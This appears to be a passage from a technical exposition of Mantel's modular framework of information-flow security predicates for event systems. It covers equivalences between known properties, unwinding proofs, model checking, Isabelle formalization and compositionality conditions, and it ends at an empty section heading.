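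| Interleaving-based GNI (IBGNI) | The same, but the other secret events may change anywhere. | secret-inputs | D, I |
| Forward correctability (FC) | GNI for one secret input at a time. If the altered input comes directly before a public input, changes may start only after that public input. | secret-inputs | BSD, BSI, and FCD and FCI with ∇ = Υ = I, Δ = ∅ |
| Nondeducibility on outputs (NDO) | A sequence is possible if its public events come from one possible trace, and its secret events and public user inputs from another. | all-secret | BSD, BSIA with ρ_UI |
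| Separability (SEP) | Every interleaving of the public events of one possible trace with the secret events of another is possible. | all-secret | BSD, BSIA with ρ_C |
| Perfect security property (PSP) | NF holds, and if a secret event can happen at some point with no secret events after it, one can insert it there without changing the rest. | all-secret | BSD, BSIA with ρ_E |

Grewe and colleagues give all eight properties in their Isabelle library, in both the original form and the predicate form. They prove that the predicate forms are well formed, but their report does not prove that these are equivalent to the originals. Mantel refers to the 2003 thesis for the equivalences. Some are immediate. For example, GNF is R written out for the secret-inputs view.

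In 2005 Mantel also gave shorter forms for SEP, NDO and PSP, with R and IA in place of BSD and BSIA. R and IA suffice because N is empty. To delete the last secret event from a trace, one can use R to remove all the secret events and then IA to put back all but the last. Each reinserted event is admissible at its old place because the original run performed it there.

### Noninference is R without N-events

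For the all-secret view, R requires that for every τ ∈ Tr there is a τ′ ∈ Tr with τ′|H = ⟨⟩ and τ′|L = τ|L. Since every event is in L or H, a trace τ′ without events in H equals τ′|L, which is τ|L. R therefore holds exactly if τ|L ∈ Tr for every τ ∈ Tr, which is the definition of noninference.

If N is not empty, there may be other candidates for τ′. For example, Journal fails noninference but satisfies R for the secret-inputs view, since ⟨l.a.l⟩ can serve as its own τ′.

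### Generalized noninterference is BSD together with BSI

Let V, N and C be the parts of the secret-inputs view. As before, t ≈ u means that t and u differ at most in N-events. One can then write generalized noninterference as

**GNI:** for all β, α, t ∈ E* and every x that is either empty or a single event in C: if β.α ∈ Tr and t|(V ∪ N) = α|(V ∪ N), then β.x.t′ ∈ Tr for some t′ ≈ t

The condition on t ensures that x.t differs from α only in secret inputs. The past β stays fixed, and if x is a newly inserted input, corrections may start only after x.

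**GNI implies BSD and BSI.** For BSD, suppose β.⟨c⟩.α ∈ Tr and α contains no confidential events. Applying GNI with ⟨c⟩.α as the part to alter, x empty and t = α gives β.t′ ∈ Tr with t′ ≈ α. For BSI, suppose β.α ∈ Tr, again with no confidential events in α. Applying GNI with x = ⟨c⟩ and t = α gives β.⟨c⟩.t′ ∈ Tr with t′ ≈ α.

**BSD and BSI imply GNI.** Suppose β.α ∈ Tr, and let x and t be as in GNI. The proof first removes the confidential events from α and then inserts those of x.t.

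For the first part, we show by induction on the number k of confidential events in α that β.α₀ ∈ Tr for some α₀ with α₀|C = ⟨⟩ and α₀|V = α|V. If k = 0, then α₀ = α works. Otherwise, we split α at its last confidential event, so that α = γ.⟨c⟩.δ. BSD gives β.γ.δ′ ∈ Tr with δ′ ≈ δ. Since γ.δ′ has the same visible events as α but only k − 1 confidential ones, the induction hypothesis applied to γ.δ′ gives the required α₀.

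For the second part, let c₁, …, cₘ be the confidential events of x.t in order. Starting from β.α₀, insert them one at a time from left to right. Put each one directly after the visible or confidential event that comes before it in x.t, or directly after β if there is none. BSI permits each insertion because no confidential events follow that place yet, and it changes only N-events that come later. By induction on m, the result is a possible trace β.u with u ≈ x.t. If x is empty, t′ = u is what GNI requires. If x is a single event, it is c₁ and stands directly after β, so u = x.t′ for some t′ ≈ t. ∎

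This proof depends on the rule about where corrections start. Zakinthinos and Lee drop the rule from their version of GNI and note that McCullough's original has it. The formula in Grewe and colleagues' library covers only the case where x is empty. It still implies BSD, but not BSI.

In a system called Detour, the library's formula holds but BSI fails. Detour's events are a secret input c, a secret output n and a public event v. Its possible traces are all sequences of c's, including the empty one, and all sequences that begin with n or v. Putting n at the front of any impossible altered sequence corrects it, so the formula holds. BSI fails because ⟨v⟩ is possible but no possible trace that begins with c contains v.

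Nondeducibility on outputs (NDO) has a similar problem. If every public event is a user input, the original requirement takes all the events of the new sequence from a single possible trace, so it holds for any system. Suppose that a public user types l in Echo, where Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩}. When the system accepts l, this user learns that h has happened. The original requirement still holds, but BSD fails because ⟨l⟩ is not a possible trace. The two forms of NDO agree for systems that never refuse a public user's input.

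### Ordering the properties

With the properties in this form, one can read most of the implications between them off those between the predicates:

```
SEP ⇒ NDO ⇒ PSP   ⇒ NF
                    ⇓
FC  ⇒ GNI ⇒ IBGNI ⇒ GNF
```

In the top row, BSIA gets weaker as ρ grows from ρ_C to ρ_UI to ρ_E. PSP implies NF because BSD implies R. In the bottom row, FC implies GNI because it has all of GNI's predicates and two more. GNI implies IBGNI because BSD implies D and BSI implies I, and IBGNI implies GNF because D implies R. The downward arrow holds because R still holds when events are moved from C to N.

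Small systems, most of which have appeared already, show that none of these arrows can be reversed. To separate FC from GNI, Mantel gives a system (called Gate here) that accepts any number of secret inputs but at most one public input. The public input must come after a secret input or after a secret output that can occur only at the start. If one deletes the only secret input before the public one, the system can still reach the public input by performing the secret output first. BSD allows this correction, but FCD with an empty Δ does not.

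| System | SEP | NDO | PSP | NF | FC | GNI | IBGNI | GNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murmur | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Murmur, with l typed by a public user | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.h⟩, ⟨h.h.l⟩} | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Journal | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gate | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
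| Detour | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Murmur satisfies noninference and the perfect security property but not separability, which would require the trace ⟨l.h⟩. It also fails the first three properties in the bottom row, because it refuses a second h. A system that refuses inputs can fail these properties even when there is no one to observe a leak. For example, a system with a single secret input h and Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩} is separable, since it has no public events, but fails IBGNI.

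Zakinthinos and Lee order the properties differently, with PSP implying GNI, which is correct under their assumption that systems never refuse an input. Suppose a system satisfies PSP and accepts every secret input at all times. Take β.α ∈ Tr with no secret inputs in α. BSD for the all-secret view lets us remove the remaining secret events from α, leaving β.(α|L). Any secret input c can happen after β, so BSIA with ρ_E lets us insert it there, giving β.⟨c⟩.(α|L). This establishes BSI for the secret-inputs view, and also FCI, because the correction adds no events. The deletion predicates follow in the same way. Under this assumption, PSP therefore implies even FC, and all the properties except NF form a single chain from SEP down to GNF.

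The ordering also shows a problem with their argument for PSP. They conclude that noninference is too strong because it rejects a secret journal of public events, which they call secure. But PSP implies noninference, so it must reject the journal too. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that PSP is the weakest property that prevents all flows from secret to public users. One could reply that if a journal may lag behind, the public events are possible without the copies, so noninference holds. But a journal that must keep up, like Journal above, fails both properties.

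### What separability adds to perfect security

SEP, NDO and PSP have the same view and share BSD, which gives all three the same protection against inferring that a secret event has happened. They differ only in ρ, which determines the public events that may influence whether a secret event can occur: none in SEP, user inputs in NDO, and all of them in PSP.

Separability (SEP) is equivalent to the perfect security property (PSP) holding for both views (L, ∅, H) and (H, ∅, L). In one direction, SEP implies PSP for the first view, and because the definition of SEP treats L and H alike, it also implies PSP for the second.

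For the other direction, suppose that PSP holds for both views. Let t be a sequence whose public events come from one possible trace and whose secret events come from another. By noninference for each view, t|L and t|H are both possible. We show by induction on length that every prefix of t is possible. Let q.⟨h⟩ be a prefix that ends in a secret event, and suppose that q is possible. The sequence (q|H).⟨h⟩ is possible because it is a prefix of t|H. Now insert the public events of q into it from left to right. Each one can happen at its place, since q itself is possible, so BSIA for the swapped view permits the insertion. The result is q.⟨h⟩. For a prefix that ends in a public event, exchange the roles of L and H. ∎

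Separability is thus perfect security plus a ban on flows from the public side to the secret side. Confidentiality alone does not justify this ban, but the ban makes sense where the secret side also needs protection from influence, which is an integrity requirement.

Other pairs of properties also differ in a single respect. NF and GNF use the same predicate with different views, and GNI and IBGNI differ only in where corrections may start.

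### New combinations, and whether the blocks were made to fit

The predicates can also be combined into new properties. In 2005 Mantel defined GNI*, a variant of GNI that uses BSIA with ρ_C in place of BSI. The two differ, for example, on a system that accepts only one secret instruction, which can arrive at any time, and that can print public messages at any time. No observer can learn anything about the instruction, but GNI fails because the system does not accept a second one. GNI* holds because a second instruction is never admissible under ρ_C. For systems that accept every secret input at all times, GNI and GNI* coincide.

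In the 2000 paper that introduced the kit, Mantel had already proposed a new property meant to leave non-critical flows unrestricted. The kit can exempt such flows by placing events in N or by enlarging ρ. Requiring BSD and BSIA with ρ_E for the secret-inputs view, for example, does both. The resulting property accepts Murmur and Journal but rejects Echo. PSP and GNI each imply this property, and it implies GNF. It also accepts the key generator, as any property with this view must.

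That a known security property can be expressed with these building blocks is weak evidence that the blocks are well designed, because Mantel seems to have chosen some of them to fit the properties. Mantel's 2002 composition paper introduced FCD and FCI and uses them to express forward correctability, and in the table ρ_UI is used only for nondeducibility on outputs. The formal criterion for a basic predicate also allows a whole security property to be declared a building block.

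There is better evidence that the predicates were not simply fitted to known definitions. The eight properties need only eight of the fourteen predicates, and five of the properties use BSD, which one would not expect if each predicate had been designed for a particular property. FCI was apparently introduced for one property, but it also appears in a weakened version of forward correctability that is still preserved under composition. Mantel also proved that the properties McLean's earlier framework can express are exactly those of the form R, or R together with IA under ρ_C, for some view. This theorem covers properties that nobody had yet named, so fitting the predicates to a list of known definitions cannot explain it.

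## Proving a predicate by unwinding and by model checking

To prove that a system has an information-flow property, one proves each of the property's predicates for each of its views. Most of the example systems so far have only a handful of traces, so one can check them all, but realistic systems usually have infinitely many. In *Bisimulation and Unwinding for Verifying Possibilistic Security Properties* (2003), Bossi, Focardi and colleagues model a store that holds up to n items. A public user can add an item at any time (event p), and a secret user can remove one whenever the store is not empty (event c). If the store is full, p still happens but changes nothing.

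With the view ({p}, ∅, {c}), one has to check BSD for every possible trace that contains c. There are infinitely many, so a direct proof needs an induction over traces, and a different system or predicate would need its own induction.

For ordinary correctness requirements, engineers often use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. But an invariant describes one run at a time, whereas BSD relates each run to a different run.

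*Unwinding* solves this problem by comparing states. A general theorem contains the induction, so one only has to check conditions on single steps of a particular system, or on two steps for the FC predicates. Mantel developed such conditions for the main deletion and insertion predicates in *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties* (2000). The mature framework has an unwinding theorem for each of the fourteen predicates.

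### State-event systems

A *state-event system* is a tuple (S, s₀, E, I, O, T). S is a set of states, s₀ ∈ S is the initial state, and E, I and O are the events, inputs and outputs as before. The transition relation T ⊆ S × E × S contains at most one triple (s, e, s′) for each state s and event e.

We write s –e→ s′ if (s, e, s′) ∈ T, and s =τ⇒ s′ if the events of the sequence τ, taken in order, lead from s to s′. We call τ *possible from* s if s =τ⇒ s′ for some s′. The sequences possible from s₀ form a prefix-closed set Tr, so every state-event system determines an event system. A state is *reachable* if some trace in Tr leads to it.

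An event thus has at most one effect in each state, and a trace leads to exactly one state. The system is still nondeterministic, because several events may be possible in the same state. The observer sees only events, not states.

Murmur has four states: s₀ at the start, s₁ after h, s₂ after l and s₃ after h.l. Its transitions are

s₀ –h→ s₁, s₀ –l→ s₂, s₁ –l→ s₃

The store has n + 1 states, one for each number of items.

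### The unwinding conditions

To apply the method, one chooses an *unwinding relation* ⋉ between states. The idea behind s ⋉ t is that whatever an observer might see from s onwards, if no more confidential events happen, they might also see from t onwards. The first condition, *output-step consistency*, ensures that the relation has this meaning:

**osc:** for all reachable s and t with s ⋉ t, every e ∈ E \ C and every s′ with s –e→ s′, there are a sequence δ ∈ (E \ C)* and a state t′ such that t =δ⇒ t′, δ|V = ⟨e⟩|V and s′ ⋉ t′

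For every step from s on a non-confidential event e, t must have a sequence δ that looks the same to the observer, and the resulting states must be related again. If e is visible, δ consists of e and any number of N-events. If e is in N, δ contains only N-events and may be empty.

The second condition concerns confidential events and depends on the predicate. In the table, s is any reachable state and c is any confidential event. The restrictions on c, v and δ in the FC predicates are the same as in FCI. "Admissible at s" means that c is admissible, in the sense of Adm, after some trace that leads to s.

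| Condition | If | then | With osc, proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrf | s –c→ s′ | s′ ⋉ s | R, D, BSD |
| lrb | (no premise) | s –c→ s′ for some s′ with s ⋉ s′ | I, BSI |
| lrbe | c is admissible at s | s –c→ s′ for some s′ with s ⋉ s′ | IA, BSIA |
| fcrf | s =⟨c.v⟩⇒ s′ | s =δ.⟨v⟩⇒ s″ for some s″ with s′ ⋉ s″ | FCD |
| fcrb | s –v→ s′ | s =⟨c⟩.δ.⟨v⟩⇒ s″ for some s″ with s′ ⋉ s″ | FCI |
| fcrbe | s –v→ s′ and c is admissible at s | s =⟨c⟩.δ.⟨v⟩⇒ s″ for some s″ with s′ ⋉ s″ | FCIA |

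The letters lrf and lrb stand for "locally respects forwards" and "locally respects backwards". For the remaining four predicates, the strict ones, one checks the conditions for the view (V ∪ N, ∅, C), using lrf for SR and SD, lrb for SI, and lrbe for SIA. All fourteen theorems therefore use osc, and together they need only six other conditions.

R and D have the same unwinding conditions as BSD, which is stronger than both. Proving R for a system that fails BSD therefore requires a method other than unwinding. An example is the system that prints its message after no instructions or after two. It satisfies R but not BSD, so no relation on its states can meet both osc and lrf, which together imply BSD.

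The condition lrb requires every reachable state to accept every confidential event, which is the same totality that BSI imposes on traces. How easy lrbe is to check depends on ρ. Under ρ_E, c is admissible at s exactly if s accepts c, so admissibility can be checked from the transitions at s alone. Under ρ_C, checking it also requires knowing which confidential events can lead to s and what can follow the same events elsewhere in the system. The condition is then no longer local, and Mantel expected it to be hard to use in practice.

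### Why the conditions prove BSD

The proof has two parts. The first extends osc from single events to sequences. Bračevac and colleagues prove it in Isabelle/HOL as a separate lemma.

**Lemma.** Suppose that osc holds, s and t are reachable, and s ⋉ t. If a sequence α without confidential events is possible from s, then some α′ ≈ α is possible from t.

*Proof.* We use induction on the length of α. If α is empty, α′ = ⟨⟩ works.

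Otherwise α = ⟨e⟩.γ for some event e ∉ C. Let s′ be the state with s –e→ s′, so that γ is possible from s′. By osc, there are δ and t′ with t =δ⇒ t′, δ|V = ⟨e⟩|V and s′ ⋉ t′. Both s′ and t′ are reachable because s and t are. The induction hypothesis for s′, t′ and γ gives some γ′ ≈ γ that is possible from t′. Let α′ = δ.γ′. It is possible from t, has no confidential events, and has the same visible events as ⟨e⟩.γ, so α′ ≈ α. ∎

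**Theorem.** If some relation ⋉ satisfies osc and lrf, then BSD holds.

*Proof.* Suppose β.⟨c⟩.α ∈ Tr, where c is confidential and α contains no confidential events.

1. Let s be the state that β leads to, and let s′ be the state with s –c→ s′. Then α is possible from s′.
2. Since s is reachable, lrf gives s′ ⋉ s.
3. By the lemma, some α′ ≈ α is possible from s.
4. Since β leads from s₀ to s, it follows that β.α′ ∈ Tr. ∎

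The proof for BSI uses the opposite direction. If β leads to s and α is possible from s, then by lrb there is a state s′ with s –c→ s′ and s ⋉ s′. By the lemma, some α′ ≈ α is possible from s′, so β.⟨c⟩.α′ ∈ Tr.

### Working through the examples

For Murmur, the relation {(s₁, s₀), (s₃, s₂)} proves BSD:

- **lrf:** The only confidential step is s₀ –h→ s₁, so the condition requires s₁ ⋉ s₀, which holds.
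- **osc for s₁ ⋉ s₀:** The only step from s₁ is s₁ –l→ s₃. The step s₀ –l→ s₂ matches it, and s₃ ⋉ s₂ holds.
- **osc for s₃ ⋉ s₂:** There are no steps from s₃, so there is nothing to match.

For insertion, no relation satisfies lrb, because only s₀ accepts h. Under ρ_E, lrbe applies only to s₀ and requires s₀ ⋉ s₁. The reversed relation {(s₀, s₁), (s₂, s₃)} satisfies this and osc, which proves BSIA. Under ρ_C, h is also admissible at s₂, which does not accept it, so lrbe fails. This matches the earlier table of insertions, where BSIA failed for β = ⟨l⟩.

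Ticker shows why δ may be longer than one event. In Ticker, either h or the timer event n must come before l. lrf requires the state after h to be related to the initial state. l can happen immediately in the state after h, and the matching sequence from the initial state is ⟨n.l⟩, which osc allows because n is in N.

For the store, we can relate every state to every state. Then osc holds because p is possible in every state, and lrf holds because all states are related. This proves BSD for infinitely many traces with almost no calculation. The same relation also lets us prove BSIA with ρ_E, so the store has the perfect security property. BSI fails because nobody can take an item out of an empty store.

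Suppose instead that a full store refused p. Taking an item out would lead from the state with n items to the state with n − 1, so lrf would require the second state to be related to the first. Then osc would require the full store to accept p, which it does not. This failure reflects a real leak, because a public user who adds more than n items knows that someone has taken one out. Bossi and colleagues let a full store accept p to prevent this inference.

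### Why the relation need not be an equivalence

Goguen and Meseguer introduced unwinding in 1984 for deterministic systems. In John Rushby's well-known 1992 version, the unwinding relation is an equivalence that relates two states if the observer cannot tell them apart. Rushby sets three conditions. The first requires related states to produce the same output, and the second requires the same action to lead from related states to related states. Mantel's osc corresponds to these two together. The third requires that a secret action always lead to a state equivalent to the one before it, and Mantel splits this condition into lrf and lrb.

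An equivalence is natural for deterministic systems that accept every action. If deleting secret actions never changes the output there, then neither does inserting them. In an event system the two can differ, as in a system that may print a message l until it receives a secret instruction h, and then stays silent:

Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩}

BSD holds, and we can prove it by relating the state after h to the initial state. An equivalence would also have to relate the initial state to the state after h, and osc would then fail because l is possible in the initial state but not after h. With a one-directional relation, we can prove that the observer never learns that h happened, even though an observer who sees l learns that h has not happened so far. Mantel notes that with an equivalence, one would have to prove the perfect security property even if one only wanted noninference.

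Because the direction matters, one can choose a separate relation for each predicate, as with Murmur above. Mantel credits three papers from 1991 to 1994 with unwinding conditions for possibilistic properties, each covering a single property and using an equivalence relation. Conditions for the individual predicates give a proof method for every property that can be assembled from them.

In 2000, Mantel required the relation to be reflexive and transitive. The mature framework drops this requirement, and the proof above uses neither property. The change makes relations easier to write down but does not make more systems provable. If a relation on the reachable states satisfies osc, so does its reflexive transitive closure, because one can match a step through any chain of related states. Adding pairs cannot violate the other conditions either.

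Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004) applied the same idea to Rushby's state-based systems. It also dropped the requirement of an equivalence and split Rushby's third condition into a left-hand and a right-hand part. These parts differ slightly from Mantel's. lrf requires that s′ ⋉ s hold after a secret step s –c→ s′, whereas von Oheimb's condition starts from a pair s ⋉ t and requires that s′ ⋉ t still hold after the step. This makes transitivity unnecessary in his setting.

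Von Oheimb also allowed an action to have several possible outcomes in the same state, whereas in Mantel's systems a modeller has to give each outcome its own event name. When actions can have several outcomes, von Oheimb's sharper results need stronger conditions, which require one outcome to preserve the relations of several observers at once. He checked the theory in Isabelle/HOL and used a related notion, nonleakage, to analyse the confidentiality of an Infineon smart-card chip. Nonleakage concerns the flow of information held in the system's state, regardless of whether actions are visible.

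### When the conditions are also necessary

An attempt at unwinding may fail because the system is insecure or because the relation is badly chosen. Mantel proved in 2000 that these are the only possible causes when N is empty.

**Theorem.** If N = ∅ and BSD holds, then some relation satisfies osc and lrf.

*Proof.* Let s ⋉ t mean that every sequence without confidential events that is possible from s is also possible from t.

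For osc, suppose s ⋉ t and s –e→ s′ with e ∉ C. Since e is possible from s, it is possible from t, so t –e→ t′ for some t′. If a sequence α without confidential events is possible from s′, then ⟨e⟩.α is possible from s and therefore from t. Since e leads from t only to t′, α is possible from t′. Hence s′ ⋉ t′.

For lrf, suppose that β leads to s and that s –c→ s′. If α has no confidential events and is possible from s′, then β.⟨c⟩.α ∈ Tr. BSD gives β.α ∈ Tr, because there are no N-events to change. Since β leads only to s, α is possible from s. Hence s′ ⋉ s. ∎

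A similar proof works for BSI and BSIA. For properties with the all-secret view that consist of these predicates, such as separability and the perfect security property, the unwinding conditions are therefore exact. They are also exact for SD, SI and SIA, because each is equivalent to a backwards-strict predicate for a view without N-events.

If N is not empty, a predicate can hold although no unwinding relation exists. Consider a system with visible events v, a and b, a confidential event c, and two N-events m and n. Its possible traces are the prefixes of

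⟨c.v.a⟩, ⟨c.v.b⟩, ⟨m.v.a⟩, ⟨n.v.b⟩

BSD holds, because we can delete c from ⟨c.v.a⟩ and insert m to get ⟨m.v.a⟩, or delete c from ⟨c.v.b⟩ and insert n to get ⟨n.v.b⟩. But unwinding fails. By lrf, the state after c must be related to the initial state. From the state after c, v can happen, after which both a and b are possible. The matching sequence from the initial state is ⟨m.v⟩ or ⟨n.v⟩, but only a is possible after ⟨m.v⟩ and only b after ⟨n.v⟩, so neither satisfies osc.

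With BSD, we can look at the whole trace before choosing m or n as the correction. With osc, we have to choose when v happens, before we know whether a or b will follow.

Mantel explains this gap through *simulation*, a standard technique for proving that one system can do everything another can. The unwinding conditions amount to a forward simulation, which matches steps from the beginning of a run to the end. There are also backward simulations, which work from the end to the beginning. The two together are known to suffice to prove any true claim of this kind, provided that one may construct an intermediate system. Mantel points out that this carries over to security proofs but does not work out the details.

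Another response is to change the definition of security to fit the proof method. Bossi and colleagues study properties based on *weak bisimulation*, which relates two systems if each can match every step of the other, up to internal steps, and the resulting systems are again related. One of these properties, strong BNDC, is defined by an unwinding condition. Whenever a secret action leads from one reachable state to another, the two states must be weakly bisimilar once further secret actions are disabled. Bossi and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient unwinding conditions for two other properties. One of these two properties, persistent BNDC, allows the system to match the secret action with internal steps.

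Both strong and persistent BNDC reject the system with m and n, and the leak they detect is real, not just an artefact of the proof method. A public user who insists on a after v will always succeed if c has happened, but may get stuck if it has not. Traces record what can happen but not what a system may refuse, so BSD does not detect the difference. Detecting leaks like this, where secret activity blocks or unblocks a system, was the main reason for using bisimulation.

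### Model checking

*Model-Checking Trace-Based Information Flow Properties* (D'Souza, Holla and colleagues, 2011) shows how to verify Mantel's predicates automatically for finite-state systems, using finite automata. A simple construction for R shows why this is possible. Let A be the set of all τ|V for τ ∈ Tr, and let B be the set of all τ|V for those τ ∈ Tr that contain no confidential events. Then R holds exactly if A ⊆ B. If the system has finitely many states, finite automata can recognize both sets, and a standard algorithm can check whether A ⊆ B. For Echo, A = {⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩} and B = {⟨⟩}, so R fails.

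For BSD we also have to keep track of the place of the deletion, because β must not change. A marker #, which is not an event of the system, can do this:

- A contains β.#.(α|V) for every possible β.⟨c⟩.α with c ∈ C and α|C = ⟨⟩.
- B contains β.#.(α|V) for every possible β.α with α|C = ⟨⟩.

Again BSD holds exactly when A ⊆ B. If the check fails, it gives an example of the leak, some β.#.ν that is in A but not in B. A run with a confidential event right after β can then produce the observation ν, but no run without that event can.

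Unlike unwinding, this method gives the right answer even if N is not empty, but it can be slow. Removing N-events from the traces makes the automaton for B nondeterministic, and the standard comparison then takes exponential time in the worst case. Unwinding can also be automated for a finite-state system. The algorithm starts with all pairs of reachable states and removes those that violate osc until none do. This leaves the largest relation that satisfies osc, and the algorithm then checks whether that relation satisfies lrf. This takes polynomial time, but it fails on systems like the one with m and n, so it makes sense to try unwinding first and use the slower check if it fails. Bossi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time check for their bisimulation-based properties, and its answer is exact.

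D'Souza and colleagues proved that every trace-based property they considered is undecidable for *pushdown systems*, which add an unbounded stack and can model recursive procedures. Given two prefix-closed sets of visible traces, L₁ and L₂, one can build a system that either performs a confidential event c followed by a trace from L₁, or performs a trace from L₂ without c. This system satisfies both R and BSD exactly when L₁ ⊆ L₂. Deciding these predicates is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether one set of traces contains another, which no algorithm can do for pushdown systems in general. D'Souza and Raghavendra later used this connection with language inclusion to study other classes of infinite-state systems.

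D'Souza and colleagues also define a simple trace-based property called weak non-inference and show that it is undecidable even for finite-state systems. The fourteen predicates are decidable for these systems, but trace-based security properties in general are not.

Grewe and colleagues list several tools that check information-flow properties automatically. CoPS checks bisimulation-based properties like those Bossi and colleagues study, Anica and the Petri Net Security Checker work on Petri nets, and CARiSMA checks UML models for properties that include some of Mantel's predicates. Each tool supports a fixed selection of properties, so a user cannot assemble a new property from predicates and check it.

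### The Isabelle check of 2018

I-MAKS, the Isabelle/HOL version of the framework, lets users assemble custom properties. The user describes a state-event system, chooses views and predicates, and must find an unwinding relation. Isabelle checks the proof that the relation satisfies the unwinding conditions, and the unwinding theorem then implies that the predicate holds.

I-MAKS also checks the theory itself, which had previously been proved only on paper. Grewe and colleagues formalized the system models, the fourteen predicates, the implications between them, the fourteen unwinding theorems and eleven theorems on composition. They found one mistake, an incorrect step in the proof of a lemma about composition. The lemma was correct, and they repaired its proof.

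This is strong evidence that the unwinding theorems are correct. It does not extend to the necessity results, because the published list of unwinding theorems covers only the sufficient direction, or to explanations in prose. For example, the prose in the 2018 report describes osc as a condition on confidential events, but the formula correctly covers all events *except* the confidential ones.

There is much less evidence about how well the method works on large systems. By 2018, other researchers had used proof assistants to verify information-flow properties of smart cards, a conference management system and a social-media platform. The last two projects used Bounded-Deducibility Security, another Isabelle framework, which supports declassification but has no building blocks for new properties. Grewe and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet used I-MAKS in comparable case studies,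 but were confident it could handle them. They also thought it needed front ends for common specification languages and integration with D'Souza and colleagues' model-checking techniques, so that users would have less to prove by hand.

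## The conditions under which predicates survive composition

Unwinding needs a relation on the states of the whole system, and the number of states can multiply with each added component. Proving a predicate for each component separately would be easier, but the composed system does not always satisfy a predicate that all its components satisfy, as a small example shows.

Let A and B be components with

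Tr_A = {⟨⟩, ⟨s⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨s.v⟩, ⟨n.v⟩}
Tr_B = {⟨⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨l⟩}

A is Ticker with its events renamed, so either the secret event s or the event n must come before the visible event v. But n is now a message from A to B instead of a timer event. For A, n is an N-event. For B, n is confidential and l is visible, and B can either receive n or print l, but not both.

Both components satisfy BSD. A satisfies it because, as in Ticker, one can delete s from ⟨s.v⟩ and then insert n. In B, the only trace with a confidential event is ⟨n⟩, and deleting n leaves ⟨⟩.

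In A ∥ B, the observer sees v and l, s is confidential and n is in N. The trace ⟨l.s.v⟩ is possible because its projections ⟨s.v⟩ and ⟨l⟩ are traces of A and B. The only possible traces without s are ⟨⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨n.v⟩ and ⟨l⟩, and none contains both v and l. An observer who sees both therefore knows that s happened, so BSD and the weaker R both fail.

The leak arises because A's correction inserts n, which B cannot perform after l. This conflict does not appear in the separate proofs because A's proof allows n to be inserted freely and B's proof only deletes n.

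Suppose instead that B accepts any number of n's at any time and can still print l once, whether or not n has arrived. B then satisfies BSI as well as BSD, and the leak disappears. Deleting s from ⟨l.s.v⟩ and inserting n gives ⟨l.n.v⟩, which is now possible. The same correction works for every other trace in which v follows s.

B must accept n at every moment and still be able to print l afterwards. If B accepts n only before l, as Murmur does, BSD fails for ⟨l.s.v⟩. If B always accepts n but can no longer print l after receiving n, BSD fails for ⟨s.v.l⟩.

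### Proper separation of views

To state the general conditions, let (V, N, C) be the view for the composed system and (Vᵢ, Nᵢ, Cᵢ) the view for component i. The component views are a *proper separation* of the overall view if

- V ∩ E₁ = V₁ and V ∩ E₂ = V₂
- C ∩ E₁ ⊆ C₁ and C ∩ E₂ ⊆ C₂
- N₁ ∩ N₂ = ∅

The first line requires the observer to see the same events in a component as in the whole system. The second requires every secret event of the whole system to be secret in each component that shares it, though a component may have additional secret events. The third prevents both components from using the same event for corrections.

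These conditions leave few options for an event that both components share:

| In component 1 | In component 2 | In the whole |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible |
| confidential | confidential | confidential or N |
| N | confidential | N |
| confidential | N | N |

A message that is an N-event for its sender must therefore be confidential for its receiver. If it were visible for the receiver, it would be visible in the composed system and so also for the sender. The third condition rules out its being an N-event for the receiver as well.

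The example shows why n should not be an N-event for the receiver, B. If it were, B would have no confidential events and would trivially satisfy all fourteen predicates, but A ∥ B would be unchanged and would still leak. If n is confidential for B, we have to check whether its presence or absence affects B's visible behavior. The secret-inputs view classifies secret messages this way automatically, since each is an output of its sender and an input of its receiver.

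An event that is visible in one component and confidential in the other violates the conditions. Mantel suggests moving it from V to N in the first component's view. Many predicates still hold after this move, as explained earlier, but the result then applies to an observer of the whole system who does not see the event.

### Well-behaved composition

Let M₁ = N₁ ∩ E₂ be the set of messages that component 1 may insert or delete in its corrections, and let M₂ = N₂ ∩ E₁ be the corresponding set for component 2. Proper separation implies that M₁ ⊆ C₂ and M₂ ⊆ C₁. A composition is *well-behaved* if it meets one of four sets of conditions.

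**Corrections affect neither component.** If M₁ = M₂ = ∅, each component can make its corrections without involving the other, and MAKS imposes no further conditions.

**Corrections affect only component 2.** In this case M₂ = ∅, but M₁ may contain messages. Component 2 must be total in M₁ and satisfy BSIA for some ρ₂. Totality makes every message in M₁ admissible at every moment, whatever ρ₂ is, so BSIA allows us to insert it anywhere after the last confidential event. We say that component 2 *absorbs* these messages. The repaired B absorbs n, but the original B does not.

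**Corrections affect only component 1.** This is the same case with the components exchanged.

**Corrections affect both components.** Each must now absorb the other's messages, but this alone is not enough. In one counterexample, components P and Q share a visible event v. P receives a secret input s, sends the message p to Q, and receives the message q from Q. In each component, v can happen at most once, either as the first event or directly after the message that component sends (p in P, q in Q). There are no other restrictions.

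P and Q both satisfy BSD and BSI. For example, after inserting s or q before v in a trace of P, one can insert p directly before v. But in P ∥ Q, inserting s before v requires inserting p, which requires q, which requires another p, and so on. No finite trace can meet all these requirements, so v can only be the first event. BSI fails because an observer who sees v knows that s did not come before it.

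To stop this regress, MAKS also requires both components to satisfy FCIA, with parameters such that

- V₁ ∩ V₂ ⊆ ∇₁ ∪ ∇₂
- M₂ ⊆ Υ₁ and M₁ ⊆ Υ₂
- M₁ ∩ Δ₁ = ∅ and M₂ ∩ Δ₂ = ∅

For every visible event v that the components share, at least one of them must then be able to take an extra message directly before v without responding with a new message before v. It may still make corrections with N-events that the other component does not share. In the example, it would be enough if P needed a p only after s and not after q. The trace ⟨s.p.q.v⟩ would then be possible, and BSI would hold.

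Mantel's 2002 conditions used BSI and FCI. The mature version, which Bračevac and colleagues formalized, replaces them with BSIA, FCIA and totality in M₁ or M₂, so a component may refuse other secret events, such as a logout before a login.

### The generalized zipping lemma

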